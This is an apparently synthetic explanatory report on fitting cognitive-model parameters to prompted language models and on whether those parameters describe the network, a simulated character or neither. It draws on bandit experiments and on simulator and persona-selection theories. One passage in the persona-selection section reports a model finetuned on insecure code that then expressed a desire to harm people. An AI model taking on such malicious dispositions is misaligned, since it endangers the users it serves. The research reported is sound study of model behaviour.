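# Cognitive parameters fitted to language models: do they describe the network, a simulated character or neither?

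## How a cognitive model is fitted to a prompted language model

A cognitive model is a small set of equations that predicts a person's next choice from earlier choices and their outcomes. Psychologists use such models in experiments on how people learn from reward and how much risk they accept. The equations contain a few parameters, which are numbers that a researcher fits by choosing the values that best predict a recorded series of choices. Over the past few years, researchers have started to run the same experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to publish the same parameters for them, such as a learning rate or a degree of risk aversion.

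In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama-3.3-70B forage for points near a predator. To its choices they fitted a risk curvature, θ, an exponent on payoffs that is below 1 for risk-averse choices and above 1 for risk-seeking ones. The fitted θ was about 0.70 after a prompt to weigh risk and safety equally, about 1.40 after a prompt to lean towards the bolder option, and 0.65 with no such instruction. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it turns one text into the next, were identical in all three cases. So 1.40 might describe Llama-3.3-70B, or a bold forager that the prompt made it play, or it might only summarise a run of choices. The bearer of a fitted parameter is whatever the parameter is true of, if it is true of anything.

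Experimenters make a good many decisions on the way to such a number, and some of those decisions matter for this question.

### The task, put into words

The usual task is a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. The player repeatedly picks one of several machines with unknown odds and sees what it pays, trying to win as much as possible overall.

To run an experiment on a language model, researchers have to turn all of it into text. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, did this with Claude 1.3, an early chat model from Anthropic. Their prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, every machine paying either half a dollar or nothing. Below that came a list of past results, one line per visit, and then a question asking which of two machines to choose next. The prompt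 ended with the word "Machine", so that the model would continue with a letter. A program read the letter, drew a payout at that machine's odds, added a line to the list and sent the entire prompt again. Each run consisted of 96 visits, and the researchers did 50 runs.

In this set-up, the model carries nothing over from one call to the next and its weights do not change while it plays, so it can learn about the game only from the list resent with each call. Researchers call this in-context learning. A "learning rate" fitted to it describes how the model's choices depend on earlier lines of the prompt.

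Studies differ in how they prompt the model and handle its replies. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, told three models that they were space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y, allowed a reply of a single token (a word or piece of a word), and counted anything other than X or Y as a trip that found no gold. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, also listed what the rejected machine would have paid, told the models not to explain themselves, and discarded the 1.4% of replies that came in the wrong format. Other experimenters let the model write out its reasoning. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) prints a reply in which the model DeepSeek calculates the average past payout of each machine, 8.5 for one and 10 for the other.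 A fit to the choices leaves out that arithmetic and uses only which machine the reply named and what that machine paid.

### The equations

Most of this work rests on the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which dates from 1972 and began as a theory of conditioning. It supposes that the player keeps a running estimate, V, of what each option is worth. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r, the player moves the estimate for that option part of the way towards r:

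new V = V + α × (r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The learning rate α sets what fraction of this error is added to the estimate. At 0 the player ignores outcomes, and at 1 the estimate becomes the latest outcome.

A second equation turns estimates into choices. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing option a is

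P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [sum of exp(β × V) over all the options]

Here β is the inverse temperature. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, whatever the estimates. As β grows, the option with the highest estimate becomes increasingly likely.

Suppose a machine has an estimated value of 0.5, the player picks it, and it pays 1. The surprise is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with α = 0.3 the estimate rises by 0.15 to 0.65. On the next trial, the player chooses between this machine and another whose estimated value is still 0.5. With β = 5, β times the difference in value is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, and the softmax rule gives a probability of about 0.68 of choosing the first machine again.

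Schubert and colleagues also fitted a version with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises:

new V = V + α⁺ × (r − V) if the outcome was better than expected
new V = V + α⁻ × (r − V) if it was worse

If the two rates are equal, this is the original rule. If α⁺ is larger, the estimate changes more after good news than after bad, which psychologists call an optimism bias. In the basic casino task, Schubert and colleagues found α⁺ = 0.87 and α⁻ = 0.10. At these rates, a payout of 1 would raise an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.94, while a payout of 0 would lower it only to 0.45.

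The data consist only of letters and payouts; V and the surprise come from the equations. The interpretation of β also depends partly on which equation a researcher puts it in. In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) put β in the update, where it multiplies the reward, and leave it out of the softmax. They call it sensitivity to reward. If the estimates start at zero, moving β from one equation to the other doesn't change any choice probability. In that case, a high β can be described as caring a great deal about reward or as following the estimates strictly, and no record of choices could favour either description.

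### Finding the best numbers

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), a guide for beginners, distinguishes parameter estimation from model comparison. Parameter estimation finds the values with which a given model best accounts for the data, while model comparison determines which of several models best accounts for them.

The standard estimation method is maximum likelihood. The researcher takes trial values, say α = 0.3 and β = 5, and goes through the record from the first choice to the last. At each step, the equations give a probability for the choice the player made, and the outcome of that choice updates the value estimates. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the record under those trial values. The researcher repeats this for other values and keeps the pair with the highest likelihood.

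In the example above, a learning rate of α = 0.3 gave a probability of 0.68 that the player would choose the winning machine again. A rate of 0.9 would have raised that machine's value to 0.95 and the probability to about 0.90. Choosing it again therefore favours 0.9 over 0.3, while switching favours 0.3, because the probability of switching is 0.32 at that rate and about 0.10 at 0.9. One choice is weak evidence, so the estimate is based on dozens or hundreds of them. Zhu and colleagues show that the fitting problem is not convex, so the likelihood may have several peaks and the search may stop on a lower one.

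Some researchers, including Schubert and colleagues, add a prior, which is a mild preference for some parameter values set before seeing the data. The choice of what to count as one participant matters more for what the fitted parameters describe. Schubert and colleagues fitted each run separately. Hayes and colleagues pooled 30 runs and estimated one set of parameters, while Wang and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which gives each run its own values but ties them to a group average. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* uses "subject" for either one person or one repetition of the experiment on a language model, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) refers to "LLM-participants". The statistics treat 50 runs of Claude 1.3 like 50 people with separate brains, even though the runs all share one set of weights.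 Schubert and colleagues also switched off random sampling, so differences between their runs must come almost entirely from the random payouts, the letters on the machines and the order of the visits.

To compare models, researchers mostly use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(N) − 2 × ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, N the number of choices and L the highest likelihood the model reaches. The lower score wins. A model with more parameters can always bend itself more closely to the data it was given, noise included, so the first term charges for each one. With 96 choices the charge is about 4.6 points. To earn its place, a second learning rate has to make the whole record nearly ten times as likely as it was with one. On Claude's choices the version with two rates did so comfortably, and Schubert and colleagues put its average probability at 0.93 against 0.07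 for the plain rule.

That figure compares only two candidates, so it can't show whether an untested third would fit better. For example, the language models that Hayes and colleagues tested judged a payout partly by how it compared with the other payout in the same round, and the best-fitting equations usually had a term for this. Equations without the term still reproduced some of the same pattern, because separate learning rates for outcomes that confirm and outcomes that contradict earlier expectations also make a player repeat past choices.

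Sometimes different parameter values fit the recorded choices equally well, so even a perfect search cannot determine which is right. This is called the identifiability problem. In prospect theory, a model of choice between gambles, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies losses, while β multiplies every difference in value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that λ and β are not jointly identifiable when the gambles involve only losses, because λ then multiplies every value too and only the product of the two affects the choices.

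The regularity of language models' choices causes a related problem. If a language model always chooses the option with the higher estimate, the likelihood keeps rising as β rises, and no finite value is best. Wang and colleagues capped β at 5, and nearly all their group averages came out above 4.98. They interpret this as real determinism rather than an effect of the cap, though they also suggest testing whether the equations are at fault. The choices were certainly very regular, but any true value above 5 would also have produced an estimate near the cap, so the estimates show little more than that β was high. Marks and Vollberg had a similar difficulty in a stock-trading task, where most conditions produced almost perfectly predictable choices and only one had enough variation for a useful estimate of loss aversion.

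### What can change while the weights stay fixed

A persona is text in a prompt that tells the model who to be or what dispositions to have. A character is the simulated figure to whom we attribute the words and choices in the output. Prompts often conflate the two. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses five persona templates, including "Adopt the persona of someone deeply" and "Your character is defined by being extremely", each followed by the same adjective. The templates differ in wording, but nobody can tell from reading them whether they produce five characters or one. Leaving out the persona may not remove the character. A chat model with no persona still answers as somebody, usually a helpful assistant (the default assistant), and a task description can itself assign a role, as the first sentence of the space-explorer prompt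 does.

An experimenter can also change the wording of a prompt without changing the persona. Hayes and colleagues added explicit comparisons to their list of past payouts, which gave the model no new facts but roughly doubled one fitted parameter. Framing is a special case in which the description of the task changes but the payoffs don't, for example when a line in the list says that "someone else played" the machine. The experimenter can also change the allowed length of the reply, since a model limited to one letter cannot write out averages before answering.

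Sampling temperature is easy to confuse with β. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step draws one of them. Temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely token. Temperature is not part of the model's weights, but it can affect the fitted parameters. When one planet gave rewards more often than the other, β for Gemini-2.5 fell from close to 5 to about 0.93 at the highest temperature Wang and colleagues tried. It hardly changed for the other two models, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1.

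Training, unlike prompting, changes a network's weights. Developers first train a network to predict text and then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Comparing a model before and after that second stage therefore means comparing two networks, even if they share a name. Marks and Vollberg compared a base model (one that has had only the first stage) with chat models, and Hayes and colleagues gave a bandit task to the base model gemma-7b. Both studies varied the weights, which a prompt cannot change.

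### Three candidate bearers

A fitted parameter may describe the network, meaning the trained weights and the computation they perform. In that case the prompt is one more input, and the parameter describes how the network responds to it. The parameter may instead describe the character, so that a θ of 1.40 belongs to the bold forager roughly as a bad temper belongs to a figure in a novel. Or it may describe neither, and only summarize the recorded choices in a way that helps predict further choices made under the same conditions.

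## The view that the parameters describe the network

Apart from the final draw of a token, the network does all the computing in these experiments. A persona affects the choices only when the weights process it, along with the list of past payouts. If an experimenter told a human volunteer to lean towards the bolder option and then fitted a θ of 1.40 to her choices, everyone would still attribute those choices to her. Researchers can also fit learning rates to networks trained only on bandit games, and these networks have no characters to play.

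Researchers tend to assume this view rather than argue for it. Okada and colleagues left Llama's persona slot empty to isolate what they call its "intrinsic task behavior", and the θ of 0.65 comes from that run. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, go further and credit language models with stable risk-taking "personalities" that differ between models.

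The obvious trouble is that 0.65 and 1.40 can't both be *the* risk curvature of one set of weights.

### A function from prompts to parameters

One reply is that only the 0.65 describes Llama itself, and the 1.40 results from Llama following its instructions. This reply needs a reason to privilege the empty slot, because the default assistant is still playing when the slot is empty. A better reply attributes a function to the network instead of a single value. Let f(p) be the θ that a researcher would fit after giving the network prompt p. Llama's three fitted values are then three points on f.

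Physical properties often work like this. A copper wire has a higher resistance at 80 degrees than at 20. Both values are true of the wire, and the rule that connects them is a property of copper. Philosophers call properties like resistance dispositions because they concern what a thing would do under given conditions. Okada and colleagues don't argue for this dispositional form of the view, which applies a general idea about properties to their numbers.

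The closest experimental match is *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which six copies of the same model played poker together for 30 sessions of 100 hands. The researchers did this for six models. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. The researchers then raised the big blind, a forced bet, from 10 chips to 200 in four levels. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 entered fewer hands as the blind rose, with a slope of −4.75 per level, while Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly reacted (0.26). The researchers call this response to stakes "risk plasticity" and treat it as varying between models, much as a wire's response to heat varies between metals. However, they measured simple frequencies rather than parameters of a cognitive model, and they varied the stakes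 rather than a persona.

The results of studies that varied the persona can be read as evidence for or against this view. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played a game about racing to develop AI, under personas with six levels of risk appetite. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper concludes that a persona works as a strong policy prompt and gives no evidence of a stable risk preference in the model. This is a fair objection to the idea of a single fixed preference, but the same personas moved one model nearly twice as far as another, which is a difference between networks under the dispositional form of the view. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found a similar difference between stages of training. Prompts about risk shifted both base models and their instruction-tuned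 versions, but the instruction-tuned ones gave more extreme and less variable answers.

The dispositional form is hard to falsify, because anything that turns inputs into outputs has some function from one to the other, even a program that picks machines by the length of the prompt. The claim is worth making only if f is regular enough to predict θ for an untried prompt, or if it differs between networks in a way that lasts. Two measurements of the copper wire predict a third quite well, but three values of θ for Llama give little idea of what it would do when prompted to play a nervous accountant.

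### Repeated runs of one network

If a parameter belongs to the network, its fitted value should be much the same each time a researcher repeats the game. Wang and colleagues ran 4,800 games of the space-explorer bandit, with 200 games of 100 trials for each of their three models in every condition. The two planets gave rewards equally often (25% of the time) or unequally (75% and 25%), and the researchers crossed this with four combinations of temperature and top-p, a setting that removes unlikely tokens before one is drawn.

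In Wang and colleagues' hierarchical fit, the group learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones, and β was nearly always at its cap of 5. The researchers interpret this combination as slow learning plus very strict choice, so that a little early luck decides the whole game. With equal planets and the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. The pattern persisted under most changes to the sampling settings, which are outside the weights, and the researchers describe the models as "parameter-locked".

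This is decent evidence that something about the play is stable, but it is less clear that this is a learning rate, at least for the equal planets. If a player stays with one planet, the estimate for that planet settles around 0.25 (counting a win as 1) and the estimate for the other stays at 0. With β at its cap of 5, the softmax rule then gives about a 22% chance of switching on each trial. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5, at the least random settings, switched after only 3% of failures. The capped equations therefore predict far more switching than took place, and the low α may partly reflect a habit of repeating the last choice. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a habit to the equations in later work. For a planet that produces a win 75% of the time, the same calculation gives about a 2% chance of switching, in line with how DeepSeek played, so the learning rates from the unequal game look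 more trustworthy.

Wang and colleagues also report that the learning rate, α, was highly reliable, while β had a reliability near zero with equal planets. This alone doesn't show that α is a trait of the network and β isn't. The reliability statistic is an intraclass correlation, ICC(3,1), which requires a set of subjects and at least two measurements of each. It is high when the differences between subjects are large and persist from one measurement to the next. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) used it on people who played the same learning task twice, five weeks apart. There the coefficient clearly measures whether the people who learned faster in the first session did so again in the second.

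Wang and colleagues computed their "test-retest" coefficients over the estimates for individual games. They don't state what the second measurement was, and a finished game can't be retested five weeks later. Whatever it was, a high coefficient means that the games differ from one another in some lasting way. The network can't be the reason, because all the games of one model share the same weights. The payouts in each game are a likelier one. The near-zero coefficient for β wrongly suggests that the parameter is unstable. β was at its ceiling in every game, so there was hardly any variation to measure, as Wang and colleagues recognise. A network that produced exactly the same α in every game would also get a coefficient of about zero, although that result would be the best evidence for the view that α describes the network.

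### Different networks, same instructions

It is more useful to treat each model as one subject and compare the differences between models with the differences between runs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide numbers for this in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave three standard psychological tests to five language models and, for comparison, to 120 people per test, with the same instructions for both.

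In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from four decks over 80 rounds, and two of the decks lose money in the long run. The two good decks pay equally well overall, but one has rarer and larger penalties. Over the last ten rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the deck with rarer penalties 88% of the time, while o4-mini chose the other good deck 80% of the time. People split about evenly between the two. The instructions can't explain this difference between the models.

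The fitted parameters also differ. In this task, Li and colleagues use "learning rate" to mean the share of the old estimate kept after each round, so a high value means a long memory. It averaged 0.71 in people and between 0.86 and 0.99 in the models. This roughly agrees with the low learning rates (α) that Wang and colleagues found, because a low α also keeps most of the old estimate.

Estimates varied very little within each model. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of this parameter was 0.0015, compared with 0.126 for people. Some of that similarity must be real, since the runs share one network. But the fit was hierarchical, which pulls individual estimates towards their group's average, sometimes very strongly. In the card-sorting test, where players must discover a matching rule that changes without notice, the standard deviation of reward sensitivity among the 120 people was only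 0.0002, and it is hard to believe that 120 students were that alike. The same shrinkage produces a standardised difference of almost 19 between people and GPT-4o on reward sensitivity, which is very large by the usual conventions, even though the two averages are 0.9974 and 0.9997.

The models differ most clearly in the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players see ten boxes in two colours, guess which colour hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. The fitted risk aversion, ρ, averaged 692 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.0018 for DeepSeek-R1, with a median of 6.4 for people. The scale exaggerates differences between large values. In Li and colleagues' equations, the value of losing a bet b with a score of S is log(1 + ρ × S × (1 − b)). Once ρ is large, the 1 hardly matters, and raising ρ further adds the same amount to the value of every bet, so the choice between bets doesn't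 change. Gemini's 692 and GPT-4o's average of 419 are therefore practically equivalent, and GPT-4o's standard deviation of 307 may come more from the formula's insensitivity to large ρ than from inconsistent play. The gap between the cautious and bold models is real, though, since Gemini typically bet under 30% of its points and DeepSeek about 90%.

The results above each come from a single test. Sun and colleagues checked whether a model that is bold in one setting is bold in others, using drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Each of six models rated how risky a situation was and then chose one of five actions. The researchers fitted a curve from rated risk to action. Its average height measures risk attitude (higher is bolder), and its steepness measures how strongly the model reacts to risk. Five of the six models kept the same order of risk attitude in all three tasks. The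 sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the agreement between the drone task and either of the others was no better than chance could produce. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the finding look stronger than it is. Still, this is about the best evidence that a fitted number can reflect something consistent about a model across tasks. The models' order on steepness changed between tasks, and Sun and colleagues accept that steepness isn't a property of the model in the same sense.

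### The network or its default assistant

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the parameters describe the network. Each network comes with its own default assistant character. If Claude's is more tolerant of risk than Gemini's, the two models' choices will differ, and the difference will recur from run to run and perhaps carry over from drones to investments, just as it would if the trait belonged to the weights. Wang and colleagues used one role, the space explorer, throughout. Sun and colleagues varied the task and the model but not the persona. Because neither study varied the character independently of the network, stable results can't show which of the two the parameters describe.

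As a robustness check, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o role-play prompts that assigned it an age, gender or ethnicity, or a risk-taking or risk-averse disposition, and ran each variant ten times. They report that the patterns of choice stayed qualitatively the same. But they did not refit the parameters, and in the betting task they checked whether GPT-4o's bets still hardly changed with the odds. A risk-taking persona could double every bet and have a very different ρ, yet still pass that check.

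Evidence from training gives the network view some support. Developers shape the default assistant mostly in finetuning, the second stage of training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, using three random seeds. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and loss aversion. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, so the biases don't seem to originate in the training that shapes the assistant. This isn't decisive, because bias scores are not fitted parameters and the assistant may itself draw on what the network learned in pretraining.

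### What should happen when the persona changes

A researcher could separate the candidates by giving several networks the same personas, wording each persona in several ways, and fitting the parameters each time. If a network had one fixed θ, the persona would make no difference. Okada and colleagues' result already rules out a fixed θ for Llama. The dispositional form allows θ to vary by any amount between personas. It predicts that two networks playing the same bold forager will still differ, and that the difference will recur with new wordings and new tasks.

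There is a little evidence that the network affects the fitted parameters even when it is simulating someone else. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini simulate the respondents to four surveys about lotteries, and fitted a standard measure of risk aversion to the answers. Fitted risk aversion was consistently higher for GPT-4o than for o1-mini, although both were simulating the same people. This is suggestive at most, because the study compared only two models.

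The opposite result would look like the one in *Stable Personas* (2026), where several models answered questionnaires about ADHD symptoms in the role of people with mild or severe symptoms. The persona accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for 0.3%. Questionnaire answers are much easier to act out than a learning rate, which a model has to produce over a hundred choices without being told the value. But if the variation in fitted parameters divided the same way, knowing which network made the choices would add almost nothing once the persona was known. A defender of the view could reply that the networks all share one disposition. That would be hard to refute, but it would make the parameter useless for telling networks apart, which is what most of these researchers want it for.

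Rewording the prompt is the stricter test. If two phrasings of the same persona changed θ as much as switching from a timid persona to a bold one, there would be no regular function to attribute to the network, and researchers could learn little from a fitted value except about the prompt that produced it.

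## The view that the parameters describe a simulated character

On the simulator view, a language model produces characters, and psychological descriptions such as "cautious" apply to those characters and not to the network. A prompt to lean towards the bolder option describes a bold character, and a network trained to continue text will tend to continue it as that character would. Okada and colleagues fitted a θ of 0.65 with the persona slot left empty. On this view, that value describes the default assistant, which is as much a character as the bold forager.

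The writers who developed this view were mainly concerned with beliefs, goals and personality. Applying it to fitted parameters extends their ideas, and this works better for some parameters than for others.

### Working out who wrote the text

A network learns to predict documents written by a vast number of people who contradict one another, so the documents as a whole express no consistent set of opinions. But a single document usually has one author, and a network that can infer what sort of person wrote it will predict the rest of it better.

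*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements (type A), some a different set (type B), and some everything in both sets, contradictions included (type O). Andreas generated 10,000 short articles without author labels and trained a small network on them. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and the other 36% only with type O. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. Starting the network in the average state for type A articles made it produce type A statements 89% of the time.

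It makes little sense to ask what a network believes when its training articles contradict each other, because an average of their claims would match no writer's beliefs. Andreas concludes that in a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, the beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". Likewise, if the writers differed in how much risk they accepted, the network has no risk parameter θ of its own, only one for whichever writer the prompt suggests.

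Andreas makes a weaker claim about real language models. He thinks they sometimes form approximate and partial representations of an author's beliefs and aims. One study he cites gave a model questions that people on the internet often get wrong. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the questions.

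A few months earlier, in *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus had compared a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during a test, but if she fails, nobody says that the laws got the question wrong, and another student might pass under the same laws. Janus calls the network the simulator and the characters simulacra, and argues that people keep wrongly drawing conclusions about the simulator from behaviour that depends on the prompt. Publishing a single degree of risk aversion for Llama would be this kind of mistake.

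The comparison has limits, and janus warns that laws and the things they govern play different roles in the two cases. One difference is that a language model's weights store most of what any of its characters knows, while the prompt describing the character may be a single page.

Commenters on *Simulators* also disagreed about how literally to take the word "simulate". Rohin Shah defended a rule of thumb for predicting what a base model will write, which is to work out what real-world process most likely produced the text so far and ask what that process would write next. He called the rule a good first approximation but literally false, since the network may not be able to do everything the process could. Oliver Habryka, who thinks the essay's core thesis is wrong, replied that the rule works because it restates the task the model was trained on. He would be surprised if it described what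 happens inside the network. If Habryka is right, a character's θ could predict choices very well without anything in the network corresponding to the character.

### Role play without a fixed role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the hidden text that sets up a chatbot. Like the opening of a play, this text introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the network then continues the assistant's lines. Describing this as role play lets people use ordinary words such as "wants" and "thinks" for the character without applying them literally to the network.

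A language model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object has, by default, chosen none, and produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues think of the character in the same way. At any point in a conversation, many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this set of characters a superposition.

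They also deny that the network has preferences or goals of its own, or an authentic voice apart from the characters it plays. On their account, if no persona is specified, the network just plays another character.

However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after finetuning. Most published fits come from finetuned chat models, so the argument is incomplete without an account of what finetuning does.

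### How later training selects an assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give such an account in *The Persona Selection Model*. The "model" in the title is a theory, and they use "persona" for what this report calls a character. According to the theory, a network learns in its first stage of training to simulate many different characters, including real people, fictional figures and fictional AIs. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the idea isn't new and cite janus, Andreas and Shanahan among others.

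In this theory, each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant's character. An example pairs a message with a reply, and training on it makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message. This explains why a model that researchers finetuned to write insecure code in response to simple requests also expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly inserts security holes is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the researchers changed the training prompts to openly request insecure code, the effect on unrelated conversations disappeared, because writing the code no longer suggested malice.

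*Story Imprinting* (2026) also tests the theory, using models finetuned only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about the Assistant. The assistants still took on traits from the characters they resembled, as one would expect if a network represents its assistant much as it represents the people in its stories.

These two results make it more plausible that the default assistant is a character with coherent traits, though neither concerns a learning rate or a risk curvature.

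### What the view predicts for fitted parameters

On this view, when a model plays a bandit or foraging game, the persona selects a character with a particular attitude to risk or way of learning. That trait shapes the model's choices, and the fitted parameters describe it. The parameters should therefore move in the direction the persona describes, as Llama's θ did. This is a weak test of the view, because a program that followed an instruction about risk without simulating a character would also pass it.

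A better test measures traits that the prompt doesn't mention. If a network is told to play a nervous accountant, θ should fall even though the prompt contains nothing about gambling, and other parameters should shift as expected for a nervous accountant. Marks and colleagues cite a case of this in training, where a model finetuned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

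It is doubtful that such traits go together in models as they do in people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, 341 people completed a risk task with real incentives before playing an AI-race game. Their scores had almost no relation to how often they made unsafe moves in the game (r = −0.015), whereas giving models personas with a high appetite for risk greatly increased their unsafe play. The two measures aren't equivalent, since the persona was an instruction repeated in every prompt and the human score came from a separate task. Still, a simulated risk-taker differs from a person who scores high on a risk test. A defender of this view could reply that networks learn from what people write about each other, and that bold people in stories are bold in everything. The prediction would then be about which traits go together in writing, and human experiments alone couldn't test it.

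Values fitted without a persona should belong to the default assistant, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) labels them that way. The experimenters ran the chat model Gemma-3-27B on the same 500 tasks with each of fifteen personas and once with none. In each of the sixteen conditions, they fitted a set of utilities, which are numbers for how strongly the model preferred each task. Okada and colleagues call the equivalent result intrinsic to Llama, and neither set of choices is evidence for one label over the other.

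A comparison with base models might help test this view. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that if later training only selects and refines a character, the base model should already contain its ingredients. Researchers can make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant by putting sample conversations before the user's request. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt with fourteen sample conversations. If the θ of 0.65 belongs to the assistant character, a base Llama playing a similar assistant should have a θ near 0.65, and the chat model should no longer have that value when it continues text in which someone else makes the choices.

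Marks and colleagues report an experiment that resembles the second half of this test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to request, and had the model continue the user's words. One task was among the model's most preferred and the other among its least preferred. In the published example, the model gave "heads", which led to the preferred task, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. The bias recurred across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%.

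So a preference associated with the assistant can affect the text even when the assistant isn't speaking. The network itself may have acquired the preference, or the assistant's traits may carry over into whatever else the network writes. If θ behaved like this, it would be hard to say what the two sides still disagreed about, because a trait that carries over into every character is very much like a trait of the network.

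### What could count against it

The leakage explanation points to a more general problem, which is that a defender of this view can explain any result. If a parameter changes with the persona, the defender can say that it describes a new character. If it stays the same, the defender can say that it belongs to the default assistant or has leaked from it.

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely different from that of real people, fictional characters or any other figure in the training text would count against their theory. Some of the fitted parameters seem to describe such behaviour. Wang and colleagues' space explorers stuck to one of two equally good planets with a rigidity few human players would show, and Li and colleagues describe the learning they found in language models as non-human.

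Marks and colleagues can explain some strange behaviour without giving up their theory. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have been using the number to send a coded message. Marks and colleagues count only the coded message as evidence against their theory. When a chatbot claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they attribute the error to the network's limited abilities, which spoil its portrayal of a competent assistant. This is reasonable for arithmetic. But if researchers explained every odd learning rate this way, no result could count against the theory, so they would have to decide before the experiment which parameters measure skill and which measure character.

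*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona, or character, as the set of hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, so that the character and the situation together predict behaviour. This definition makes the claim easier to test, because a θ fitted to a bold forager then belongs to the character only if it also helps predict what the same character does elsewhere, for instance when buying insurance.

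The character should also stay roughly the same when the network changes. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compares models before and after further training and finds that training can make a model respond more strongly to personas overall but less to a particular attribute. The same description therefore produces somewhat different characters at different stages of training. A defender can accept some variation, since two novelists given the same description would also write different people. But if predicting the character's θ requires knowing which network produced it, the network contributes part of the value, as the dispositional form of the network view holds.

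### Characters that the text leaves unfinished

A novel can describe a man as impatient without establishing whether he would leave a slot machine after three losses or four. The characters in these experiments are described in even less detail. The instruction "Lean towards the bolder option" has no obvious bearing on how quickly the forager learns, yet fitting produces a learning rate for him to two decimal places.

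janus considers such gaps normal. A few pages of text leave most of the situation they describe unspecified, so the simulation is "lazily-rendered", with details filled in when the text requires them. In a bandit task, the player's habits are filled in one choice at a time, and the only evidence of them is the list of past results. If that list shows someone staying with a machine through several losses, a reasonable prediction for the next line is that the player stays again. The player's stubbornness would then come partly from the opening rounds, much as the object in twenty questions comes from the answers already given. This might partly explain why early luck mattered so much in Wang and colleagues' games. An experimenter could check by rewriting the early choices, keeping the payout odds the same, and seeing whether the later choices follow the invented player's habits.

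A fitted value may also mix several characters together. *R²A* (2026) expresses this in a formula, which in simplified notation is

P(choices | task, persona) = sum over characters z of P(z | task, persona) × P(choices | task, z)

The first factor in the formula is the probability that the network settles on a particular character, and the second is the probability that this character makes these choices. The formula describes behaviour and doesn't require two separate mechanisms inside the network. Suppose a vague persona produces a cautious player with a θ of 0.7 in half of the runs and a bold player with a θ of 1.4 in the other half. A single θ fitted to all the runs would probably fall between these values and describe neither player.

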